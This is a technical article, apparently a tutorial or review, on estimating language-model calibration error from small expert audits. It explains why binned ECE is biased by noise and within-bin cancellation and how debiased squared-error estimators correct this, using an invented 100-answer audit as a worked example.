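# Estimating calibration error from small expert-audited samples

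## Calibration error and what an expert audit can observe

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, a language model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are correct. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities depart from this ideal. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) catalogues 82 major ways to define it.

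Researchers often measure calibration on questions with an answer key, which lets a program mark thousands of answers at almost no cost. Many answers that people care about have no key. Only a specialist can say whether a model has explained a scan correctly to a patient or proved a new theorem, and specialists can usually check only dozens or hundreds of answers. When a model has stated a confidence with each of several thousand answers and an expert has checked perhaps a hundred, the problem is to estimate from those hundred how far to trust the confidences across the whole collection.

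### Confidence, correctness and the calibration curve

Confidence means the probability, between 0 and 1, that a model assigns to its own answer being correct. One extra prompt can be enough to obtain it. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions to six models, then showed each model its own answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100, which they divided by 100. It is debatable whether such a score is really a probability, and Boie and colleagues caution that different models may use the scale differently. This matters little for an audit, because a user who reads "90% certain" will probably take it as a probability, and the auditor wants to know whether the user can safely do so.

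The pool is the full set of $N$ answers of interest. Answer $i$ has a confidence $c_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Such labels also work when a question has more than two possible answers. For a classifier with many possible outputs, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) keeps only the probability of the top choice and records whether that choice was right. An audit is an expert's verdict, correct or incorrect, on one answer. The word also refers to the whole set of verdicts.

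The calibration curve gives the true share of correct answers at each level of confidence:

$$a(c) = \Pr(y = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = c).$$

A perfectly calibrated model has $a(c) = c$ everywhere, and an overconfident model's curve lies below that line. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated because, as Lane points out, an answer at confidence 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is correct and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Calibration is a property of groups of answers. If ten answers all have confidence 0.7 and seven are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated on those ten. When confidences rarely repeat, the pool may hold only one answer at exactly 0.713, so $a(c)$ has to be read as the long-run share of correct answers among answers of that kind.

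### Three targets

An auditor might want any of three quantities. The overall confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole pool:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i).$$

The absolute calibration error, also known as the L1 error, is the average distance between confidence and the calibration curve:

$$E_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |c_i - a(c_i)|.$$

The squared calibration error replaces the distance by its square:

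$$E_2^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(c_i - a(c_i)\bigr)^2,$$

and its square root $E_2$ is the L2 error. $E_1$ is the easiest to explain to a layperson, because it is simply the average number of probability points by which the confidence is off. $E_2^2$ penalises a few large departures more than many small ones.

The gap $G$ is by far the easiest of the three to estimate, but it can be zero even when the model is badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states confidence 0.9 on 50 of them and gets 30 right, an accuracy of 0.6. It states 0.5 on the other 50 and gets 40 right, an accuracy of 0.8. Mean confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.7, so $G$ is zero. Yet both stated confidences are 0.3 away from the curve, so $E_1 = 0.30$, $E_2^2 = 0.09$ and $E_2 = 0.30$. Someone who relied only on the high-confidence answers would expect 10% of them to be wrong, when in fact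 40% are.

In general

$$|G| \le E_1 \le E_2.$$

Overconfidence in one place can cancel underconfidence in another in $G$, but not in $E_1$. The two are equal in size when all the errors point the same way. When $G$ is positive, $E_1 - G$ is exactly twice the underconfidence averaged over the whole pool, so the pair is more informative than either number alone. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions that combine text and images, and found all eight overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 points. The best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, had a gap $G$ of 0.101 and a binned estimate of $E_1$ of 0.108. The difference of 0.007 means that underconfidence contributed less than 0.004 and nearly all of the measured miscalibration was overconfidence.

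### Cheap confidences, dear verdicts

The auditor can collect the confidence for every item in the pool by generating some extra model output. Mean confidence then has no sampling error, so any remaining uncertainty about $G$ comes from estimating accuracy.

Confidences alone, however many, give no information about calibration error. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues this with two hypothetical models that state identical confidences, one perfectly calibrated and the other badly miscalibrated. A method that never uses a verdict must return the same estimate for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them, however much computation it uses.

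The cost of an expert verdict varies widely by field. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) puts one professional pass over 10,000 translated segments at about \$48,920, a little under \$5 each, while *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to \$500 an hour for oncologists. An hour per verdict is realistic, since experts in *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work tasks, needed more than an hour on average to grade one comparison. At one hour per answer and \$500 an hour, 100 oncologist verdicts would cost \$50,000, roughly the same as the professional pass over 10,000 translated segments.

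Real expert audits are correspondingly small. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of three open-source software projects, paid them by the hour, and had them review 296 AI-written patches as they would review a contribution from a stranger. Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the project's automated tests. Auditing mathematics takes even more labour. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 mathematicians refereed 39 AI solutions to unpublished research problems, with at least two referees per solution, in return for modest research funding. Both audits provide evidence about accuracy and the labour that expert verdicts take, but neither yields a calibration error because neither recorded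 the models' confidence.

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full arrangement of pool and audit, though with a larger audit. Three models answered simulated patients' questions and gave a confidence from 1 to 10 for each of 12,000 answers. Radiologists then checked a random 1,200. The paper correlates confidence with a three-point quality score but doesn't convert it to a probability, so $E_1$ and $E_2^2$ are undefined there until someone specifies what probability each confidence score represents.

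Having a program compare each answer with a reference list saves the expert's fee, but the resulting labels can be badly wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a case in which human annotators judged 115 of 141 answers to trivia-style questions correct. Exact matching against the references rejected 48 of those 115 and accepted none of the wrong answers, so it put accuracy at 48% instead of the annotators' 82%. An auditor who used the matching labels would have overstated the confidence gap by 34 points, several times the calibration error of a good model.

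Spending money on an audit does not always produce a verdict. *UQ* (2025) posed unsolved questions to models, and 144 of the questions received a candidate answer that passed an automatic screen. Human reviewers checked the answers to 91 of these questions and confirmed 10.

### Binned ECE and the reliability diagram

Even a complete audit would not reveal $a(c)$ directly, because each verdict is a 0 or a 1 and the curve is a probability. The usual remedy is to group answers of similar confidence and use the share of correct ones in each group as a stand-in for the curve. With $n$ audited answers in $B$ groups, or bins, of which bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with mean confidence $\bar c_b$ and observed accuracy $\bar y_b$, the expected calibration error is

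$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar c_b - \bar y_b\bigr|.$$

This is a plug-in estimate, which replaces the true frequencies in the formula for $E_1$ with observed ones. The word "expected" in the name is historical and implies nothing about the estimate's average behaviour.

Equal-width bins span equal intervals of confidence, for instance ten bins of width 0.1. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of answers, so they are narrow where confidences are dense and wide where they are sparse. Equal-width bins are easier to read but can leave some bins nearly empty, which is a problem with only 100 verdicts. With either scheme, pooling answers can bias the estimate. Kumar and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. With few verdicts, an opposite and usually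 stronger effect raises the binned ECE.

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and observed accuracy on the vertical axis, with one marker per bin and a diagonal line for perfect calibration. The binned ECE is the average vertical distance from the markers to the diagonal, weighted by bin size. Lane recommends placing each marker at the bin's mean confidence, since the midpoint of the interval is misleading when answers cluster at one end. Error bars on the markers are worthwhile because in a small audit they are often longer than the distances from the markers to the diagonal.

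### An invented audit of 100 answers

The numbers in this invented example are simple enough to rework by hand under any method. A model has given 10,000 answers, each at one of three confidence levels. An expert checks 100 of them, drawn at random within each level in proportion to the number of answers at that level, though other ways of dividing the sample are possible and sometimes better.

| Group | Answers in pool | Confidence | True accuracy (hidden from auditor) | Audited | Found correct | Observed accuracy | Observed gap |
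|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 60 | 55 | 0.917 | 0.033 |
| B | 2,500 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 25 | 17 | 0.680 | 0.120 |
| C | 1,500 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 15 | 8 | 0.533 | 0.067 |

The true values, which the auditor is trying to learn, are

$$E_1 = 0.6(0.05) + 0.25(0.10) + 0.15(0.05) = 0.0625,$$

$$E_2^2 = 0.6(0.05)^2 + 0.25(0.10)^2 + 0.15(0.05)^2 = 0.004375,$$

with $E_2 \approx 0.066$. Mean confidence is 0.86 and true accuracy 0.7975, so $G$ is also 0.0625. It equals $E_1$ because the model is overconfident in all three groups.

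Now the auditor's side. With one bin per group, the binned ECE is

$$0.60\,(0.0333) + 0.25\,(0.12) + 0.15\,(0.0667) = 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.06.$$

The expert found 80 of 100 answers correct, so the estimated overall gap is also $0.86 - 0.80 = 0.06$. Both estimates are very close to 0.0625, mostly by luck. If two more answers in group A had been correct, its observed accuracy would have been exactly 0.95 and both estimates would have dropped to 0.04.

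Chance matters this much because right and wrong answers scatter widely around the curve. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, equals the squared calibration error plus the average of $a(c)\,(1 - a(c))$, which is the part due to scatter alone. In this pool the Brier score is 0.148, and the squared calibration error makes up 0.004375 of it, about 3%.

Bias, variance and coverage describe how an estimator performs under that scatter. All three are defined over an imaginary series of repeated audits, each with a fresh random draw of 60, 25 and 15 answers from the same pool. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average over the series and the true value. Variance is the spread of the estimates around their own average, and its square root is the standard deviation. Observed accuracy has no bias in any group, but its standard deviation is about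 0.04 in A, 0.09 in B and 0.13 in C, while the gaps to be measured are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. The estimated overall gap varies less, averaging exactly 0.0625 with a standard deviation of about 0.038. Coverage applies to confidence intervals. If the auditor computed a 95% interval after every audit, coverage would be the share of those intervals that contained the true value, which is at least 95% for a sound method.

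## Why binned calibration error misleads in small samples

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin, which lowers the binned ECE. Chance scatter in each bin's observed accuracy raises it, because taking the absolute value or square makes deviations in either direction count as miscalibration. Narrower bins reduce cancellation but increase scatter. With about 100 verdicts, scatter alone can give a perfectly calibrated model a binned ECE of 0.10.

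### Cancellation inside a bin

Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.8 to 1.0. Half of its answers have confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.95, and the other half have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so its gap is zero. But confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each half, so the true $E_1$ is 0.10. Collecting more verdicts would not reveal this error, but splitting the bin at 0.9 would.

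Cancellation can hide error but can't create it. If bin $b$ holds $N_b$ answers of the pool, then

$$\Bigl|\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i \in b}\bigl(c_i - a(c_i)\bigr)\Bigr| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i \in b}\bigl|c_i - a(c_i)\bigr|,$$

because positive and negative gaps offset each other only on the left. The underestimation result of Kumar and colleagues follows when the bins are added up, and it holds for squared error too. Splitting a bin either raises the binned value towards the truth or leaves it unchanged.

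Binning can hide a very large calibration error. In a construction by Kumar and colleagues, all confidences are close to 0.5. Within each bin, every answer below a cutoff confidence is correct and every answer above it is wrong, and the cutoff is chosen so that the bin's accuracy equals its mean confidence. The binned error is therefore exactly 0. But the true L2 error is at least 0.49, because the accuracy $a(c)$ at each confidence $c$ is either 0 or 1, while $c$ is about 0.5.

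Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, describe a milder case where accuracy alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the stated confidence, 25 times over the range. The true squared error is 0.04, but ten bins can capture at most 0.016 of it. They also restate a theorem that when confidences can take any value in an interval, no estimator is accurate for every possible calibration curve, however many verdicts it uses.

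Curves this jagged are unlikely in practice. A curve that is too flat is a more realistic danger. Suppose confidences are spread evenly from 0.7 to 0.9 but accuracy is 0.8 throughout. A single bin over this range has a gap of zero, while the true $E_1$ is 0.05. Gaps cancel only if the curve crosses the diagonal inside a bin. The curve in the running example never crosses the diagonal, so no gaps would cancel even with one bin for the whole pool.

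Kumar and colleagues also looked for hidden error in a real image classifier, using 25,000 labelled images. With the usual 15 bins, its L2 error appeared to be about 0.02, but with finer bins they found it was at least twice that. But noise also makes the measured error rise with the number of bins, so in a small audit such a rise is poor evidence of cancellation.

### Noise that looks like miscalibration

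Suppose all answers in bin $b$ have the same confidence $c_b$ and that the bin's true accuracy is $a_b$. The observed gap is the true gap plus a chance error, which has mean zero and variance $a_b(1-a_b)/n_b$. Squaring the observed gap and averaging over repeated audits gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c_b - \bar y_b)^2\bigr] = (c_b - a_b)^2 + \frac{a_b(1-a_b)}{n_b}.$$

The cross term has vanished because the chance error averages to zero, but its square does not. Weighting each bin by $n_b/n$ and summing gives the average of the plug-in estimate of the squared error:

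$$\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}(c_b - a_b)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{B} a_b(1-a_b).$$

The second sum is the inflation. Each occupied bin adds its outcome variance divided by the total number of audits, regardless of the bin's size $n_b$. Chatterjee and Barber show that the inflation is at most $B/n$. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, the inflation is close to $B/(6n)$, because $c(1-c)$ averages 1/6 over that range.

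In the running example, the outcome variances are 0.09, 0.21 and 0.2475. Their sum, 0.5475, divided by the 100 audits, adds about 0.0055 to the expected squared estimate. This raises it from the true 0.0044 to about 0.0099, so more than half of it is noise. The one audit in the example gives 0.0049, which is close to the true value by chance, but the auditor can't know that.

More bins would inflate the estimate further. Suppose the auditor splits the same 100 answers into 20 bins of five, with twelve bins in group A, five in B and three in C. Answers within a group all have the same confidence, so finer bins reveal no additional miscalibration. But the inflation grows to 0.029 and the expected squared estimate to 0.033, more than seven times the true value. With one answer per bin, the squared estimate is the Brier score, which averages 0.148 here.

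### The noise floor of binned ECE

The average of an absolute value depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its variance, so binned ECE needs its own calculation. It is easiest for a perfectly calibrated model, where every observed gap is pure chance. If the bin holds enough audits, that gap is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{a_b(1-a_b)/n_b}$. The average size of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Summing over bins gives

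$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}}\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sqrt{n_b\,a_b(1-a_b)}.$$

With equal-mass bins, each holding $n/B$ audits at an accuracy near $p$, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}}\bigr] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average binned ECE of about $0.32\sqrt{B/n}$. The table gives values of this noise floor.

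| Audits | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The best calibrated of the eight models that Choi and colleagues tested had a binned ECE of 0.108. With 100 audits in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would get nearly the same score from sampling noise alone. Halving this noise takes four times as many audits, so reducing it to 0.01 with ten bins would take about 10,000.

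*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) derives the same floor for evaluating a neural network that infers a simulator's unknown settings. The paper's rule of thumb is that the normal approximation needs at least five expected correct and five expected wrong answers per bin. At an accuracy of 0.8, that means at least 25 audits per bin, and every entry in the table's first two rows has fewer. The errors are still tolerable. Exact binomial sums give 0.097 for 100 audits in ten bins. In the worst case, 30 audits in 15 bins, they give 0.26, compared with 0.23 in the table.

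The paper also shows how much of a measured ECE can be noise. On a queueing simulator with 1,000 test cases, increasing the number of bins from 5 to 50 raised the network's ECE from 0.025 to 0.059 and the noise floor from 0.019 to 0.056. Almost all of the increase in ECE is therefore noise, but someone who saw only the ECE would conclude that calibration is more than twice as bad with 50 bins.

The running example has only three bins and many confidences near 1, where outcomes vary less, so its floor is lower. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would have an average binned error of about 0.044. The model in the example, whose true $E_1$ is 0.0625, would average about 0.075 over repeated audits. The observed 0.06 lies between these averages, so it is weak evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

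### Why the best number of bins grows with the sample

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put both errors into one formula. They assume that the calibration curve has no jumps and that its slope never exceeds some number $L$. For equal-width bins, the expected distance between the binned ECE and the true $E_1$ is then at most

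$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}.$$

The first term bounds the miscalibration that binning can hide. Neither the confidence nor the curve can change much within a bin of width $1/B$, so gaps of opposite sign have little room to cancel. The second term bounds the noise and, like the floor above, grows with $\sqrt{B/n}$. More audits shrink only the second term, so larger samples call for more bins. The sum is smallest when $B$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$, so ten times as many audits justify only about twice as many bins. The remaining error also shrinks slowly, by a factor of about two for every tenfold increase in audits.

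The formula is more useful for growth rates than for actual values. With 100 audits and $L = 1$, the slope of a perfectly calibrated curve, the bound is smallest at about ten bins, where it equals 0.57. This is too loose to be informative, since an auditor would already expect the calibration error to be within 0.57 of the estimate.

Practical rules for choosing $B$ use only the sample size. For 100 audits, the cube root of the sample size gives five bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the Sturges rule, $\log_2 n + 1$ rounded up, which gives eight. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, use the square root, which gives ten. At an accuracy of 0.8, their noise floors are 0.07, 0.09 and 0.10, so none of the rules makes a calibration error of 0.05 easy to see. The best number of bins also depends on the shape of the calibration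 curve, which these rules ignore. One bin is best for a perfectly calibrated model, since there is no miscalibration to detect, while a curve that crosses the diagonal several times needs more.

Keeping a fixed number of answers in each bin is a mistake. Chatterjee and Barber simulated audits with an average of 20 answers per bin, so that $B = n/20$. The ratio $B/n$ then stays constant, and the upward bias persisted however large the sample became. Using ten bins at every sample size also failed, because it missed rapid oscillations in the curve.

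Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, shows both failures in one simulation. The simulation uses forecasts of a continuous quantity rather than right and wrong answers, but the trade-off is the same. The miscalibration oscillates through 50 cycles and has an L1 error of 0.127. With 5,000 observations and few bins, the oscillations average out and a test misses them. Kipnis's formula allows up to 303 bins before scatter pushes the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates above 10%. That limit grows with the square of the sample size, so for 100 observations it is below one bin. The formula is an approximation for large numbers of bins and shouldn't be taken literally there, but a small audit clearly can't detect miscalibration of this kind.

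### Skewed confidences and nearly empty bins

*Rescaling confidence* (2026) finds that when language models give their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, most answers fall on two or three values, such as 95 and 100. Most equal-width bins are then empty or nearly empty, and a small shift in a boundary can move many answers from one bin to another. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the binned ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins.

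Empty bins add nothing to the sum, but nearly empty ones add more noise than their size warrants. In the formula for the floor, a bin's contribution grows with $\sqrt{n_b}$, so at equal outcome variance a bin of four audited answers contributes a quarter as much noise as a bin of 64, though it holds a sixteenth as many answers. Sparse bins also tend to lie at middling confidence, where outcomes vary most. The variance is 0.25 at an accuracy of 0.5 and under 0.05 at 0.95. The crowded top bin combines confidences of 0.91 and 0.99, and errors of opposite sign can cancel there. Ten nominal bins may thus have the resolution of two or three, while the sparse bins still add noise.

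Evidence is mixed on whether equal-mass bins help. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found less bias with them than with equal-width bins in simulations modelled on image classifiers. *Mixed neural posterior estimation* found that they raise the noise floor. Both findings are plausible. At a given outcome variance, the sum of $\sqrt{n_b}$ is largest when all bins are the same size, so equal-mass bins have the highest floor. But when most confidences are close to 1, most equal-mass bins lie where outcomes vary little, while equal-width bins also cover the middle range, where outcomes vary more. This especially affects the squared error, whose root Roelofs and colleagues measured, because a sparse bin adds as much to its floor as a full bin with the same outcome variance.

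Equal-mass bins can't meaningfully separate answers with tied confidences. In the running example, 60 of the 100 audited answers have confidence 0.95, and any bin boundary among them would be arbitrary. When a model uses only a few confidence values, one bin per value is better. This prevents errors at different values from cancelling and adds no more noise than necessary, although a value with only two or three audited answers still needs to be merged with a neighbouring value.

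### How comparisons between models can reverse

The bias affects models with different numbers of audits differently, so it does not cancel when they are compared. Suppose one model is perfectly calibrated and has 100 audits, and another is overconfident by 0.05 everywhere and has 1,000. Both have an accuracy of 0.8, and the auditor uses ten equal-mass bins for each. On average, the binned ECE is about 0.10 for the perfectly calibrated model and about 0.054 for the overconfident one, so the calibrated model appears to have almost twice the calibration error.

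Equal sample sizes don't guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose two models have 100 audited answers each, again in ten equal-mass bins. One is perfectly calibrated, with confidences close to 0.6. The other has confidences close to 0.95 but an accuracy of 0.90. The binned error averages about 0.12 for the calibrated model and about 0.085 for the overconfident one, because the accuracy in each bin varies more when answers are right 60% of the time than when they are right 90% of the time. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, a binned L2 estimate of 12% from 200 samples could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

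Binned ECE can also mislead when a developer compares two versions of the same model. Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence but is right 80% of the time, and the developer recalibrates it to state 0.8. The true calibration error falls from 0.10 to zero, but with 100 audited items in ten bins, the average binned ECE falls only from 0.121 to 0.097. If the developer uses a separate audit sample for each version, the recalibrated one will look worse roughly a quarter of the time. Noise inflates its ECE more because its true gap is zero, so every chance error counts as miscalibration, whereas chance errors above and below a large gap mostly offset each other. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) reports that small test sets understated the benefit of recalibrating image classifiers and sometimes made a real improvement look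 like a decline.

Such errors can lead to the wrong choice of method. Roelofs and colleagues used binned error to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. For only three classifiers, this choice matched the one based on their reference estimate, which came from fitting smooth curves to the full data.

Changing the bins does not always reverse a ranking. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares a model's published confidences with two recalibrated versions on 1,065 items. As the number of equal-width bins rises from 5 to 20, the calibration error of the published confidences rises from 0.133 to 0.156, but the order of the three versions never changes. The order is also the same with ten equal-mass bins, though the best version's lead over the runner-up shrinks from 0.035 to 0.014. The three versions share the same items and labels,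 and the best has roughly half the error of the published confidences. An auditor with 100 verdicts can meet the first of these conditions by comparing models on the same questions, but cannot control how much the models' errors differ.

A model can also get a low calibration error by giving every answer a confidence close to its overall accuracy. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), recalibrated verbal confidence stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%, and so had a lower binned ECE than a signal based on behavioural consensus on the same 842 questions. But the consensus signal was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, measured by how much accuracy varied between confidence groups, and it had the better Brier score.

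## Correcting the bias of binned estimates

Sampling noise inflates the binned squared error by an amount that depends only on the true accuracy in each bin and the number of audits. An auditor can estimate that amount from the same verdicts and subtract it. In an audit with fixed group sizes, like the running example, this removes the bias completely. The corrected estimate still varies a lot, however, and can be negative. For the absolute error, only an approximate correction exists.

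### The debiased squared error

When the answers in a bin share the confidence $c_b$, noise inflates the bin's squared gap by $a_b(1-a_b)/n_b$ on average. The auditor doesn't know the true accuracy $a_b$. Using the observed accuracy instead almost works, but $\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)$ is a little too small on average. Because $\mathbb{E}[\bar y_b^2] = a_b^2 + a_b(1-a_b)/n_b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)\bigr] = a_b - a_b^2 - \frac{a_b(1-a_b)}{n_b} = \frac{n_b-1}{n_b}\,a_b(1-a_b).$$

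Dividing by $n_b-1$ instead of $n_b$ makes up the shortfall, so the correction $v_b = \bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)/(n_b-1)$ averages exactly $a_b(1-a_b)/n_b$. Subtracting it in every bin gives the debiased estimate:

$$\widehat{E_2^2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{B} n_b\left[(c_b-\bar y_b)^2 - v_b\right].$$

The correction comes from meteorology, where forecasters call the squared calibration error "reliability" and compute it as one of three parts of the Brier score. Bröcker (*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, 2012) warned that the parts computed from observed data overstate how good a forecast could become through recalibration, and recommended better estimators. Ferro and Fricker (*A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, 2012) showed that the standard calculation overestimates the reliability term and proposed a less biased version. Kumar and colleagues later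 analysed the estimator for machine learning.

Ferro and Fricker also showed that no decomposition of the Brier score is completely unbiased. Their result is consistent with the derivation above, which took the bin sizes as given. A forecaster usually can't control how many forecasts fall into each bin, and the scatter within a bin can't be estimated from fewer than two forecasts. But an auditor knows every confidence in the pool before requesting any verdicts, and so can choose how many audits each group gets. If every group gets at least two audits, and the number of audits is proportional to the group's size, the debiased estimate of the squared error is exactly unbiased.

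Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated 100 samples of 250 forecasts with six possible values and a true squared error of 0.034. On average, the plug-in estimate was too high by 0.0032 and the corrected estimate was too low by 0.0012. With only 100 samples, that remaining bias could be due to chance. The correction lowered the average estimate by 0.0044, almost exactly the inflation the formula predicts. But it reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by only about 5%, because most of the error was random variation, which the correction does not remove.

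The correction can matter even with thousands of verdicts if calibration is good. Siegert also analysed ten years of daily forecasts of unusually warm days in Dresden, using ten bins. The correction reduced the estimated squared error from 0.0009 to 0.0004, with a standard deviation of about 0.00045.

### The same estimate from pairs of answers

A second way of writing the estimate makes it clearer why the correction works. Let $r_i = c_i - y_i$ be the residual of answer $i$, meaning its confidence minus its label. The squared gap of a bin is its mean residual squared, which multiplies every residual by every other and also by itself. The product of two different answers' residuals averages to the squared true gap, because their chance errors are independent. A residual multiplied by itself is never negative, so its scatter can't average out. Leaving out these self-products gives the debiased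 estimate for the bin:

$$\frac{1}{n_b(n_b-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} r_i r_j = (c_b-\bar y_b)^2 - v_b.$$

Group C of the running audit is small enough to check by hand. Its confidence is 0.6, so a correct answer has residual −0.4 and a wrong one has residual 0.6. The 8 correct and 7 wrong answers form 105 pairs. The product of the two residuals is 0.16 in the 28 pairs where both answers are correct, 0.36 in the 21 where both are wrong, and −0.24 in the 56 where one is correct and the other is wrong. The average product over all pairs is −0.0133.

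A bin with one audit has no pairs, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. One verdict isn't enough to separate miscalibration from scatter. Conventions for such bins differ. According to *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on estimating many kinds of calibration error, the reference implementation of the debiased estimator counts them as zero. The version Siegert writes out keeps their uncorrected squared gap. For one answer at confidence 0.6 in an audit of 100, this adds 0.0016 if the answer is correct and 0.0036 if it is wrong, while the squared error of the whole running pool is 0.0044. Counting the bin as zero avoids that noise but treats the bin as perfectly calibrated. Merging it with a neighbouring bin is usually better than either.

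Bins with two or three audits have only a few pairs. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2021) points out that the correction becomes large in small bins whose labels vary a lot. For example, in a bin with one correct and one wrong answer, the correction is 0.25 before weighting.

Mimori and colleagues also apply the same algebra to a single answer judged by several experts. The verdicts on that answer take the place of the bin, and at least two are needed. The result measures how far the confidence in each answer is from that answer's own chance of a favourable verdict. This is a stricter target than calibration, because a model's answers at confidence 0.7 can receive favourable verdicts 70% of the time overall even if their individual chances range from near 0 to near 1.

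The two forms differ when confidences vary within a bin. The average over pairs is still an unbiased estimate of the squared difference between the bin's mean confidence and its true accuracy, but the formula with $\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)$ leaves out the spread of the confidences. This makes little difference in a bin of width 0.1, where evenly spread confidences have a variance of about 0.0008, compared with 0.16 for outcomes at an accuracy of 0.8. Neither form measures miscalibration that cancels within the bin.

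### A negative estimate in the running audit

The table shows the calculation for the 100 audited answers, with each group's part already weighted by its size and all figures rounded.

| Group | Plug-in part | Correction | Debiased part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00067 | 0.00078 | −0.00011 |
| B | 0.00360 | 0.00227 | 0.00133 |
| C | 0.00067 | 0.00267 | −0.00200 |
| Total | 0.00493 | 0.00571 | −0.00078 |

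The estimate is about −0.0008, although a squared error can't be negative and the true value is 0.0044. Group C has 15% of the answers but accounts for nearly half of the correction, because it has few audits and its outcomes are split almost evenly.

A negative value means the observed gaps are smaller than scatter alone would typically produce, but it doesn't mean the model is well calibrated. Over repeated audits of this pool, the debiased estimate averages exactly 0.0044 with a standard deviation of about 0.0074, and it is negative in about one audit in three. The plug-in estimate averages 0.0099 and varies about as much. Debiasing reduces the root-mean-square error from about 0.0093 to 0.0074, but the remaining error is still larger than the quantity the auditor wants to measure.

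Any unbiased estimator of the squared error must sometimes be negative, because its average for a perfectly calibrated model must be zero and negative values have to balance the positive ones. In the smallest case, a model with confidence 0.5 and two audits, the estimate is 0.25 if the two verdicts agree and −0.25 if they differ. If the true accuracy is 0.5, both outcomes are equally likely and the average is zero. If the true accuracy is 0.9, the verdicts agree 82% of the time and the average is 0.16, the correct squared gap between accuracy and confidence.

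An auditor who has to publish one number may prefer to replace a negative value with zero. Berta and colleagues show that this never makes an individual estimate worse, since zero is always closer to the truth than a negative number. It also never turns an underestimate into an overestimate. But it raises the average estimate, in the running pool from 0.0044 to about 0.0051. Berta and colleagues bound this upward bias by the standard deviation of the estimate, so the bias shrinks as the audit grows.

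An auditor who wants the average squared error of 20 models should average the raw estimates, including negative ones, and set only the final result to zero if it is negative. Setting negative estimates to zero before averaging would bring the bias back, and averaging over more models would not remove it. Setting the negative parts of individual bins to zero before adding them up would also bring the bias back. In the running example, doing this for groups A and C would give a total of 0.0013.

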